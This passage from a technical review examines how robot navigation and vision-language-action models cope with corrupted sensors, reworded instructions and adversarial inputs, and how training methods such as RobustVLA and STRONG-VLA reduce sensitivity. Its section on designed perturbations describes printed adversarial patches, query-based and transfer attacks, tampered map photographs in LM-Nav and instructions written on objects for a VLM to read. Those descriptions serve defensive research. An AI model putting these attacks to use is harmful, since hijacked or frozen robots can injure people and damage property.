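| False echoes from corners and glossy surfaces | 27 | 34 | 47 | 53 |
| Readings rounded to fewer levels | 49 | 51 | 51 | not given |

VLFM's design explains most of this contrast. A corrupted colour image distorts BLIP-2's score, which may send the robot to a less promising room first, but the obstacle map remains correct and the robot can still drive. The detectors also get many chances to find the target as the robot moves, whereas NaVid needs a usable image for every action.

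Noisy depth readings affect the map, the target's estimated position and the movement policy. VLFM converts each depth image into points in space and marks those at obstacle height on its map. Random errors could therefore fill open floor with false obstacles and close off the frontiers, and VLFM ends its search when no frontiers remain. Rounding shifts the readings by a limited amount without scattering them, which may be why it did almost no harm. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the components separately, so it isn't known which one fails first.

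They also attribute VLFM's tolerance of bad images to BLIP-2's broad pretraining. That may be true, but separating the effect of pretraining from that of VLFM's design would require testing VLFM with a different VLM.

How much an agent relies on a sensor doesn't fully predict how much its success falls when that sensor degrades. ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone, yet random depth noise lowered its success on RxR by only 3 points. Missing readings lowered it from 56% to 37%, and rounding lowered it from 65% to 48% on R2R. ETPNav passes the depth image through a trained network, which may average out random errors but have no good way to fill large gaps. WMNav makes its decisions mostly from colour images and uses depth only to locate things in space, which is consistent with its small losses.

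VLFM's score of 0.94 corresponds to success in about 47% of episodes, so the most robust agent by this measure still failed more than half the time. VLFM's collapse under noisy depth readings may not carry over to a physical robot, because Yokoyama and colleagues replaced the depth-based movement policy with the manufacturer's navigation software when they ran VLFM on the four-legged robot Spot.

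Jiang and colleagues report that agents usually take longer routes when they succeed despite corrupted images. Their averages don't show this for VLFM or Uni-NaVid, which retained the same fraction of their success rate and of their SPL, the measure that penalises detours. Corruption may have made these agents fail mainly on harder routes, which would hide some of the detours. ETPNav did take less efficient routes under depth corruption, retaining 87% of its success rate but only 79% of its SPL.

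### Directions in another style

To test the effect of wording, Jiang and colleagues had the language model LLaMA-3.1 rewrite each set of directions in four styles. They also put important words in capital letters and, in a separate test, replaced less important words with a mask symbol. The table shows the change in success rate on RxR, in percentage points.

| Change to the directions | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
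|---|---|---|---|
| Important words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |
| Masking at 50% | −12 | −21 | −28 |

Capitalization barely affected success rates, while a change of style lowered them by 13 to 40 points. ETPNav's success rate fell from about 56% with the original directions to less than 20% with a formal rewrite. Formal rewriting harmed all three agents more than masking at 50% did, even though masking removes words and rewriting is supposed to preserve the meaning.

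Some of the rewritten directions may not describe the original route. Jiang and colleagues describe no check on whether each rewrite still led to the same place, and omitting a single "left" can make the route wrong. Thomas and Thomas audited their own machine-written paraphrases and found that paraphrasing can change the meaning. Until someone checks the rewritten directions, the 40-point loss is an upper estimate of the effect of style alone.

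Jiang and colleagues attribute the losses to unfamiliar vocabulary and to the way tokenizers split rare words. Vocabulary is the more convincing explanation. The professional and formal versions, which were full of rare synonyms, caused the largest losses. ETPNav, which has the smallest language component and was trained on a narrow range of directions, lost the most. Capital letters caused no losses, even though they also change the tokens unless the tokenizer ignores case.

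Training data also seems to explain Uni-NaVid's results in other languages. The model succeeded in 59% of clean episodes with directions in American English and 55% in Indian English, but only 12% in Hindi and 11% in Telugu. ETPNav, which had training data in all of these languages, stayed between 54% and 60%.

The benchmark's overall retention scores for instructions are 0.64 for NaVid, 0.58 for Uni-NaVid and 0.48 for ETPNav. These scores are a poor measure of sensitivity to rewording because they also include malicious prompts and heavy masking. At 100% masking, which removes the directions entirely, all three agents moved almost at random.

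### A few runs in one laboratory

Jiang and colleagues then ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a robotics laboratory and counted the moves and turns each agent needed to reach the goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 steps | 25 steps |
| Low light with noise | failed | 50 steps |
| Black-out | failed | 52 steps |
| Masked instruction | 41 steps | failed |
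| Professional style | 55 steps | failed |

As in simulation, ETPNav handled degraded images better than Uni-NaVid did, but handled changed instructions worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trial supports their main findings, and they report improvements from two of the four remedies they tested in simulation.

The trial is much weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the paper doesn't report the number of runs per condition. If each entry is a single run, a failure in the laboratory could easily have happened without any corruption, since Uni-NaVid failed in more than 40% of simulated English episodes with clean inputs. Even three failures in three runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

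Many of the differences in simulation are also too small for such a trial to detect. Under black-out, for example, Uni-NaVid lost 10 points more than ETPNav. A tester would need almost 400 runs of each agent to reliably detect a 10-point difference between success rates near 40%. A tester also can't tell whether the difference between 50 and 42 steps is meaningful without knowing how much the step count varies between identical runs.

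### Collisions and look-alike places

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, ran more trials on physical robots, with five models that take no verbal instructions. GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer receive recent camera images and a picture of the goal, and return points for the robot to drive to. For longer routes, they follow a series of photographs that a person recorded by driving the robot along the same path.

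The tests used a tracked robot called Bunker and the four-legged Spot. Bunker drove along a 3.7-metre corridor, around a 28-metre office loop and across a snowy car park. Spot climbed stairs and, in a test called Arena, had to leave through one door, pass two open doors and enter the third on the left. Each model had 3 to 10 trials per route. Only Bunker's results show how well the models avoid obstacles, because Spot has its own collision avoidance.

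| Model | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office | Goal declared, Arena | Average distance left, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not tested | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m |

These failures happened without any added perturbation. Guerrier and colleagues attribute the collisions to poor geometric understanding and to training data with too few examples of obstacles and recoveries. NoMaD's corridor results may have a different cause. That route ends at a cardboard box, and NoMaD never detected that it had arrived, so it may have driven on into the box.

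In the Arena test, NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled that they had reached the goal in every trial, but on average NoMaD was 8 metres short of it and CrossFormer 10.6 metres. The models had apparently mistaken one doorway for another, which is the opposite fault to oversensitivity. Similar surroundings didn't always cause this error, since GNM, ViNT and NoMaD recognised the goal in every trial on a route with two identical staircases.

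Guerrier and colleagues suggest that ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer confused the doorways because they share an image encoder, but this contradicts their own description of the models, in which NaviBridger and CrossFormer have different encoders. GNM, the simplest model, did best in the Arena and in the snow, but its lead is uncertain because each route had only three trials.

The test of blur and sun flare was much smaller. Guerrier and colleagues applied these effects to the stored photographs of the corridor and left the live camera images unchanged, so the test imitates a map recorded in bad conditions rather than a camera that blurs while the robot drives. They tested only GNM and ViNT, the two models that had managed the corridor without collisions, three times with each effect.

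Both models still ended up close to the goal, on average between 0.2 and 0.6 metres away, but they recognised it in only 8 of 12 trials, compared with 6 of 6 with clean photographs. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that a degraded map makes arrival harder to detect. GNM did worst with blurred photographs, recognising the goal in one of three trials.

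### Driving answers without visual evidence

A VLM that answers questions about road scenes can look robust because the image has little influence on its answers. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on clean images, 15 kinds of corrupted image, and completely black images. Another language model scored the answers and their explanations. On questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, GPT-4o's score with black images was about 96% of its score with clean ones.

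The multiple-choice results show why steady scores can be misleading. On questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Although GPT-4o did better by the measures of robustness used so far, Qwen's drop is more reassuring because a model that relies on the camera should do worse without it.

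Xie and colleagues found that a model could guess answers from clues in the questions. Each question names the camera and gives the object's position in the picture, which can suggest how the object is moving. Common answers such as "going ahead" also tend to be right on the road, although the researchers balanced the answers in their test to reduce this advantage. People did clearly worse with corrupted images, so the corruptions removed useful information.

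The models could sometimes detect that an image was corrupted, but their answers rarely mentioned it unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, many models replied more often that they couldn't determine the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points. The benchmark treats this as worse performance, but in a car, declining to answer may be safer than a lucky guess.

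All 12 models are now old, and newer tests give more mixed results. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), the three strongest general models lost 11 to 17 points without an image but only 1 to 4 with a corrupted one, so they did make some use of the image. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar found that small open models still often gave confident driving advice for a blank image.

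Gangisetty and colleagues also reworded their yes-or-no questions. The models' answers to questions about weather were consistent across wordings 78.5% to 87.1% of the time. For questions about the positions and movements of road users, consistency was only 55% to 61%, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

A model's confidence is a poor warning sign when images degrade. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) added glare to images from a set of questions about objects around a car. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, while its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it.

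The effect of glare depended on the questions. On a set based on the French driving theory test, it changed the same model's accuracy by less than a point. Mammen and colleagues note that those questions also draw on knowledge of driving, which a model can use even when it can't make out the scene. The glare was not a small perturbation, since it turned the centre of the bright spot completely white.

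Some driving models output the car's path, so their errors can affect its motion more directly than a wrong answer about a road scene. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows scenes in which one such model, ReCogDrive-8B, planned a safe path with a clean image and a collision with a corrupted one. The paper selected scenes where this model failed, so they don't show how often it fails. In another selected scene, a different model's planning score fell only from 94.4 to 86.4 as the blur radius rose to 5. At a radius of 6 its path left the road, a failure that testing only up to 5 would have missed.

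## Perturbations designed to cause failure

An adversarial perturbation is designed to make a particular model fail, unlike blur, low light or reworded directions. It can do as much damage as a far larger accidental change, because the attacker can choose the change to each pixel so that all the changes shift the output in the same direction.

### How small changes add up

A linear model shows the difference. Take a 50-by-50 greyscale image with pixel values $x_i$, and give each pixel a weight $w_i$ of either +1 or −1. The model computes the score

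$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{2500} w_i x_i$$

and changes its answer when $s$ falls below zero. Suppose the score is 5. Changing every pixel by 0.002 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $2500 \times 0.002 = 5$, which brings it to the boundary. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel. The score then typically moves by only $\sqrt{2500} \times 0.002 = 0.1$, one fiftieth as much.

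With $n$ inputs of equal weight, the ratio between the two effects is $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the ratio is about 388.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar example with 2,500 inputs. A random change had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case one to alter the class in 1% of cases. The factor is smaller than 50, the square root of 2,500, because a few random changes align much better with the worst-case direction than a typical one does.

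An attacker doesn't need full control over the input. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), an attacker of a linear model who can search only $m$ random directions out of $d$ needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as one who can search all of them. With 1% of the directions, the change must be about ten times as large, which may still be too small to see in a complex image.

Testing with random noise is a poor way to find out whether a classifier is vulnerable to small designed perturbations. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that accurate classifiers could tolerate large random changes and still fail under small designed ones. It also showed that detecting this vulnerability by random sampling may require computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

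Robot models aren't linear, but a smooth model responds almost linearly to a small enough change, so the argument still holds approximately for smooth models. It doesn't cover accidental changes such as a moved camera or a new lamp, which alter neighbouring pixels together, because the effects of those pixel changes need not cancel. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ compares an attack with random noise, so it can't be used to estimate how much less harmful a bumped camera is than an attack.

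### Altered photographs in LM-Nav's map

*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack on LM-Nav, a navigation system that plans routes over a map of stored photographs that CLIP matches to landmarks. The attack altered some of the photographs so that they looked unchanged to a person but had embeddings close to those of a different picture or of a landmark's name. The reported image-quality figures correspond to a typical change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

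Islam and colleagues tested ten routes on each of two outdoor maps, which had 278 and 241 places. The attack changed LM-Nav's planned route and end point in all 20 cases. The route ended at the attackers' chosen place in 90% of cases on the larger map but 30% on the smaller one. They attribute the misses to the way LM-Nav adds up scores across landmarks, which lets a strong match earlier on the route outweigh the last one.

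The experiments used recorded maps on a workstation, so they show what LM-Nav would plan rather than where a physical robot drove. An attacker must be able to change the stored photographs and must know the landmarks in the user's request. Somebody with that access could simply swap the photographs or edit the map. Subtle changes to the photographs are more dangerous mainly because an operator who looked through them wouldn't notice anything wrong.

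When Islam and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to both altered and original photographs, the embeddings of the altered ones moved much further. A fixed threshold on this movement correctly classified 96.3% of a balanced set, with an F1 score, which combines missed alterations and false alarms, of 0.961. These figures imply that the check missed about 7% of the altered photographs and raised almost no false alarms.

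That is a good result for such a simple check, but Islam and colleagues warn that the right amount of noise may vary between datasets. They also didn't test the check against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

### Printed patches and what the attacker must know

Recent attacks on VLAs mostly use a patch, a pattern that an attacker could print and leave in the camera's view. A patch often covers only 5% of the image, but it can change those pixels by a large amount because they can take any colour.

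Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use foundation models, and sorted attackers by how much access they have to the system. A white-box attacker can see everything inside the model, a black-box attacker can see only its inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker can see something in between.

The most ambitious attacks assume white-box access. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make a robot carry out a different task from the one its user requested. These attacks need a separate perturbation for each model and each pair of tasks.

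In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed patches that look like ordinary pictures and make a robot arm freeze or move in a fixed direction. They made one version with white-box access to the model. They made the other by querying the model about 200,000 times per patch, using only the images and instructions they submitted and the actions it returned.

An attacker may instead design a patch using one model and hope that it also works on others. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch made with a version of OpenVLA against 11 other models. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests patches made with the world-action model FastWAM against four other policies. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with even less access, who knows only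 the public VLM from which developers built the VLA.

The table gives success rates in percent on simulated LIBERO tasks. The control patch is an ordinary picture in Han and colleagues' study and a random pattern in the others.

| What the attacker can use | Study | Model attacked | No patch | Control patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | 76.5 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
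| The model's answers to queries | Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | 76.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| A different robot model | Fu and colleagues | 11 models, average | 87.3 | 84.9 | 38.4 |
| A different robot model | Liu and colleagues | 4 models, average | 96.7 | 85.5 | 37.9 |
| The public parent VLM | Pang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| The public parent VLM | Pang and colleagues | UniVLA | 93.1 | 67.6 | 46.0 |
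| The public parent VLM | Pang and colleagues | π0.5 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 |

Designed patches always did more harm than controls, but the controls sometimes caused much of the loss themselves. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a random pattern alone accounted for more than half of the drop for both OpenVLA and UniVLA. Comparing a designed patch only with a clean scene therefore overstates the effect of the design. The effect of a random pattern also varied between studies. One covering 5% of the image lowered UniVLA's performance by about 26 percentage points in Pang and colleagues' tests but by only 2 in Fu and colleagues' tests, which used different trained versions of the model.

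### Which models a patch carries over to

The models attacked differed greatly in how often they failed, which averages don't show. Three of the 11 models in Fu and colleagues' test were other versions of OpenVLA, and they failed almost every time. The four versions of UniVLA succeeded in 26% of episodes on average. The four versions of CronusVLA succeeded in 79%, down from 92% without a patch.

A patch's effect also depends on whether the VLM used to make it is related to the model under attack. When Pang and colleagues made patches with a VLM unrelated to OpenVLA, the patches did no more harm than a random pattern. This suggests that a company could reduce the risk by not disclosing which VLM it started from, although many developers publish this information.

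π0.5 was the exception even with the correct parent. Pang and colleagues give two reasons: its training changed much of the original VLM, and it computes actions by refining them over many steps, which could smooth out a disturbance. The second reason can't be sufficient. π0 also refines its actions step by step, yet Liu and colleagues' two patches cut its success from 93% to between 24% and 26%. π0.5 may therefore be hard to attack through its parent VLM but vulnerable to a patch made with a more closely related policy.

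### Trials on real robots

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest physical result in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their gray-box attacker sees only the start of a run but can use some information from inside the model. They tested a printed patch 18 cm wide on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition.

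These drops are far too large to be due to chance. But the trial had no printed control patch, so some of the loss may have come simply from a large, unfamiliar square being in view. In the simulated tests, control patches lowered average success by 2 to 26 points, so this effect probably can't explain the full losses of 50 and 60 points.

In simulation, Wang, Han and colleagues' adversarial patches made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of episodes. Blurring the image reduced the failure rate only to 80.2%, and JPEG compression only to 79.2%.

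The other evidence from physical robots is more limited. Han and colleagues showed a real arm that stopped putting bread into a basket when their patch came into view, continued when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but they give no success rates. Ye and colleagues also report that their attacks worked on real robots, as do Liu and colleagues. Pang and colleagues tested no physical robots, so it remains unknown whether knowing the parent VLM is enough to stop one.

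### Who could carry out such an attack

A visitor or an employee could leave a printed pattern in a room without any technical skill. Designing a pattern that works is harder, and the difficulty depends mainly on whether models related to the robot's are publicly available.

Wang, Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that an attacker can work with a public model and never see the version a company has trained for its own tasks. They made patches with seven existing methods, using only LIBERO's Spatial tasks. With any of these patches, OpenVLA's success rate was at most 10% on all four task sets. One of the methods, UPA-RFAS, reduced it to zero. When Pang and colleagues adapted the same method to use only the parent VLM, OpenVLA still succeeded in 41.5% of episodes. The test conditions differed,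 but the gap suggests that access to a closely related model helps an attacker a lot.

Keeping a model closed makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. At five queries per second, 200,000 queries would take about 11 hours, and the attacker would have to submit chosen images and read the resulting actions. Somebody who owns the same product might manage that, but a passer-by couldn't. Some attacks need no such access, such as writing an instruction on an object for a VLM to read.

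Attackers can also use tampered model files, software packages and cloud services, as Gong and colleagues describe, and an attacker who can already alter the robot's software has little reason to print a patch.

Laboratory tests leave out much of what would happen in a workplace. Someone may notice a patch and throw it away, although this is less likely with the ordinary-looking ones. Objects and people may also block the camera's view of it. Liu and colleagues' patches were less effective at three other positions on the table, where they left success rates of 50% to 91%, compared with 24% to 50% in the main test.

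These studies also count an unfinished task as a successful attack, whether the arm froze or knocked something over, and they don't measure injuries or damage. Stopping is often the least dangerous outcome. A robot that carries out a task chosen by an attacker could do serious harm without appearing to malfunction.

Some robots could detect a patch with sensors they already have. Wang, Li and Xu found that patches which work across tasks tend to distort how the model perceives the robot's own arm. Joint sensors measure the arm's actual position, and a patch can't change their readings. Their method compares that position with the one inferred from the model's visual features and raises an alarm if the two differ. Attacks they redesigned to evade the check were less effective. The comparison requires a calibrated camera, so a badly bumped camera might also trigger the alarm.

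### What attacks imply about ordinary disturbances

A successful attack proves that a damaging input exists, but it doesn't show how often a robot will meet one by accident. OpenVLA had a 0% success rate with the patch Han and colleagues designed, while an ordinary picture lowered its success rate by 16 points. The result with the ordinary picture is a better guide to how the model would perform in a kitchen with a new poster on the wall.

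An image can cause failures even if it wasn't designed to. When Fu and colleagues pasted a plain picture of a robot arm into the camera image, the version of OpenVLA trained on the Spatial tasks failed in 66% of episodes, compared with 27% with random noise and 16% with no patch. The same picture barely affected CronusVLA. A second robot or a photograph of one could plausibly confuse some models in the same way, so it makes sense to include such objects in ordinary tests.

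Resistance to one kind of perturbation doesn't guarantee resistance to another. π0.5 lost only 3 points to Pang and colleagues' patch but 26 to the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. A robot that passes tests with blur, noise and clutter may still be easy to attack, since those tests don't search for the worst case.

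## Training and run-time methods that reduce sensitivity

Developers can make a robot less sensitive by training its model differently or by adding a step that runs alongside the model. A gain on the perturbations used in training is weak evidence of a general improvement. These methods can also lower performance on clean inputs or slow the robot down.

### Augmentation, consistency and the worst case

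Suppose a demonstrator took action $a$ after input $x$. Augmentation replaces $x$ with a random variant $x'$, such as a darker image, and trains the policy to take the same action. The paraphrase training that made OpenVLA less sensitive to wording is one example. Worst-case training instead searches the permitted variants $V(x)$ for the one on which the policy $\pi_\theta$ has the highest loss $\ell$:

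$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in V(x)} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x'), a\big)\Big].$$

Consistency training adds a penalty when the policy acts differently on equivalent inputs:

$$\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \pi_\theta(x')\rVert^2.$$

A policy that always made the same movement would have a penalty of zero, so developers combine the penalty with the ordinary loss. A similar penalty didn't reliably make language models' answers more consistent when prompts were reworded.

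### RobustVLA

Guo and colleagues built their training method, RobustVLA, mainly around π0. This model generates an action chunk by starting with random numbers $\epsilon$ and moving them towards a usable action. In training, it receives a mixture of $\epsilon$ and a demonstrated chunk $A$ and predicts the direction from one to the other. If $o$ stands for the images and instruction, $\tau$ for the mixing proportion and $v_\theta$ for the prediction, the loss is

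$$\mathcal{L}(o, A) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon,\ o) - (A - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

RobustVLA adds two terms to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(o, A) + \max_{|\delta| \le 0.03} \mathcal{L}(o, A + \delta) + \max_{|\eta| \le 8/255} \mathcal{L}(\omega(o) + \eta,\ A).$$

The output term shifts each value of the demonstrated action by up to 0.03, denoted $\delta$, in the direction the model fits worst. The input term applies a perturbation $\omega$, such as a rotated image or a reworded instruction, plus a designed change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and trains the model to output the demonstrated action anyway. Strictly, this is worst-case augmentation, because it compares the model's output with the demonstrated action rather than with the model's output on the clean input. Guo and colleagues describe it as enforcing consistent actions.

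The output term can't teach the robot to recover from a mistake, because the recorded images stay the same when $\delta$ changes the action. The model is never trained on the images that would have followed the wrong movement.

To choose $\omega$, RobustVLA treats the perturbations as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. At training step $n$, it picks the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

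$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is the normalised increase in loss that the perturbation causes and $n_i$ is how often the method has picked it. Suppose that after 100 steps dead pixels have $r = 0.5$ and 40 picks, while blur has $r = 0.2$ and 10 picks. The totals are 0.84 and 0.88, so the method picks blur, although dead pixels have done more harm so far. The square root keeps it from neglecting perturbations it has rarely tried.

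The table shows average success rates on LIBERO in percent. "Random choice" is π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations, without the bandit or the output term. BYOVLA (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*) leaves the model unchanged and edits distracting parts of the image while the robot works.

| Perturbation | π0 | Random choice | BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
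|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Actions | 44.5 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| Camera images | 62.6 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Environment | 74.8 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instruction | 80.9 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| All 17 perturbations | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise RobustVLA's gains over BYOVLA, which are 12.6 percentage points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA. Its gains over the unmodified models are larger, at 14.0 and 13.2 points. Random pixel noise and dead pixels account for nearly half of the total gain on both models.

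RobustVLA helps much less when the perturbation is small, because π0 already tolerates mild noise well. RobustVLA beat π0 by 1.9 points with image noise at 3.9% of the pixel range, and by 74.7 points with noise at 35%.

The training helped only modestly against perturbations it didn't include. When something pushed the arm, success rose from 37.1% to 40.8%. Among the action errors, success improved most with a constant offset of 0.03, from 23.0% to 42.3%, but that offset is within the limit Guo and colleagues used in training.

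The overall average fell from 76.6% to 69.3% without the bandit rule, to 64.8% without the input term, and to 71.7% without the output term. The model trained on random perturbations handled noisy pixels better than π0 but handled rewording and extra objects worse, possibly because it had overfitted to a few easy perturbations.

Guo and colleagues tested the policies on a real Fairino FR5 arm, where all of them succeeded in every clean trial after training on 25 demonstrations per task. They then added neon light, extra objects, motor and communication faults, digital image noise, and spoken instructions with dialect or irrelevant words. Under these disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate over four tasks was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. On one task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of perturbed trials with 25 demonstrations, while π0 reached 65.0% with 100 demonstrations. With 160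 trials per policy, chance can't explain the overall difference, but most of these disturbances resemble the ones RobustVLA trained on.

RobustVLA takes about 11 seconds per episode, roughly the same as π0. Training takes more computation, because each step includes two searches of three gradient calculations each.

### Training on perturbed data and then on clean data

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that clean and perturbed examples make conflicting demands, because a policy needs fine detail in a clean image but has to ignore some of it in a corrupted one. Their method therefore trains the model in separate stages, first on perturbed instructions and then on perturbed images, both of increasing severity, and finally on clean data alone.

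The table gives success rates in percent for OpenVLA. "Joint training" mixes clean and perturbed data in a single stage.

| Perturbation | Unmodified | Joint training | STRONG-VLA without the clean stage | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in training | 47.1 | 65.6 | 60.3 | 68.1 |
| Text, not in training | 44.9 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Images, in training | 47.0 | 51.1 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| Images, not in training | 68.6 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 68.6 |

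Most of the improvement comes from the perturbed data rather than the order of training. Joint training achieved 18.4 of the 21.0 points gained on familiar text perturbations and nearly all of the gain on familiar image perturbations. The evidence that clean and perturbed text conflict during training is also weak, since their gradients in the unmodified model had a cosine similarity of 0.09, which means they were nearly unrelated rather than opposed.

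The test in the last row could hardly have shown a gain, so it is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. The unseen image perturbations were changing versions of familiar noise, and the unmodified model succeeded in 68.6% of those episodes, compared with 70.3% of clean ones. The unseen text perturbations were harder. When an instruction included irrelevant descriptions of other objects, STRONG-VLA raised π0's success rate from 3.0% to 23.3%, so the model still failed in most episodes.

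Without perturbation, the method lowered the success rate by 1.0 point for OpenVLA and 0.8 for OpenVLA-OFT but raised it by 2.8 for π0. Xie, Yan and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm, where the method raised the number of successes in 100 perturbed runs from 31 to 66. More than half of the extra successes came from one task with corrupted instructions. On the other task, successes without perturbation fell from 8 of 10 to 6 of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

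STRONG-VLA also shows how closely robustness depends on the training data. Under strong random pixel noise, OpenVLA trained with STRONG-VLA scored only 1.0%, while RobustVLA, which trains with heavier noise, reached 60.9%. Under colour changes, STRONG-VLA did better, with 69.3% against RobustVLA's 38.1%. The RobustVLA figures match those Guo and colleagues published, so this comparison probably combines results from two test setups.

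Training on LIBERO-Plus data transfers only partly, even from one set of camera positions to another. Fei and colleagues used this training to raise OpenVLA-OFT's total score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the retrained model with a different set of camera positions. It succeeded in 65.2% of episodes, compared with 50.3% for OpenVLA-OFT without this training. The retrained model's success rate was 88.1% after small camera shifts but 42.1% after large ones.

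### Correcting the vision encoder after a camera change

The main result of Li, Zhang and colleagues, presented at CVPR 2026, is that a very small correction can restore most of a policy's performance after someone moves the camera. Without a correction, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of episodes from new camera positions. The simplest correction rescales and shifts the embedding $F$ of each image patch:

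$$\hat F = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists element by element. The lists $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each contain 2,048 values, which are the same for every patch and every image. Training these 4,096 values on one demonstration per task from the new position raised the success rate to 87.1%. A second method, which makes a limited adjustment to the vision encoder's weights with 4.7 million trainable values, achieved 90.8%. Adapting the whole model with 467 million values did no better, at 90.3%.

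The arm could hardly have learned a new movement from so few values, applied identically to every image, so its movement skills must have survived the camera change. This supports Li, Zhang and colleagues' view that the policy fails because its action part receives unfamiliar embeddings.

The fault could still lie outside the vision encoder. A mismatch between two parts of a model can be repaired by changing either part, and there is no comparison with an equally small correction to the later layers.

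The theoretical argument in the supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* adds little. It assumes that a simple correction can bring embeddings from the new camera close to the average embedding from the old one, then shows that the policy's actions would be close to its actions for that average. But if every image produced the average embedding, the policy couldn't tell where a mug was.

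Such a small repair is enough, perhaps because moving the camera does not change how the robot should move. A new starting pose requires a different movement, so the same repair would probably not be enough.

In practice, someone has to notice that the camera has moved and record a new demonstration of each task. The published tables don't show whether the corrected model still works from the old position. The model's scores under new lighting, textures and image noise rose slightly. The supplement describes success on five tasks with a real Franka arm but doesn't give success rates.

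### Four remedies for navigation

Jiang and colleagues compared three methods for helping the navigation agent ETPNav cope with poor camera and depth images. Augmentation added corruptions to the training images. Distillation trained a student model on corrupted inputs to reproduce the decisions and internal features of a teacher model that had been trained with augmentation. The third method added adapters, small modules trained to correct the image features while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

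The table shows the share of clean success that ETPNav retained on R2R.

| Remedy | Colour corruption | Depth corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption for each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, same corruption for a whole episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

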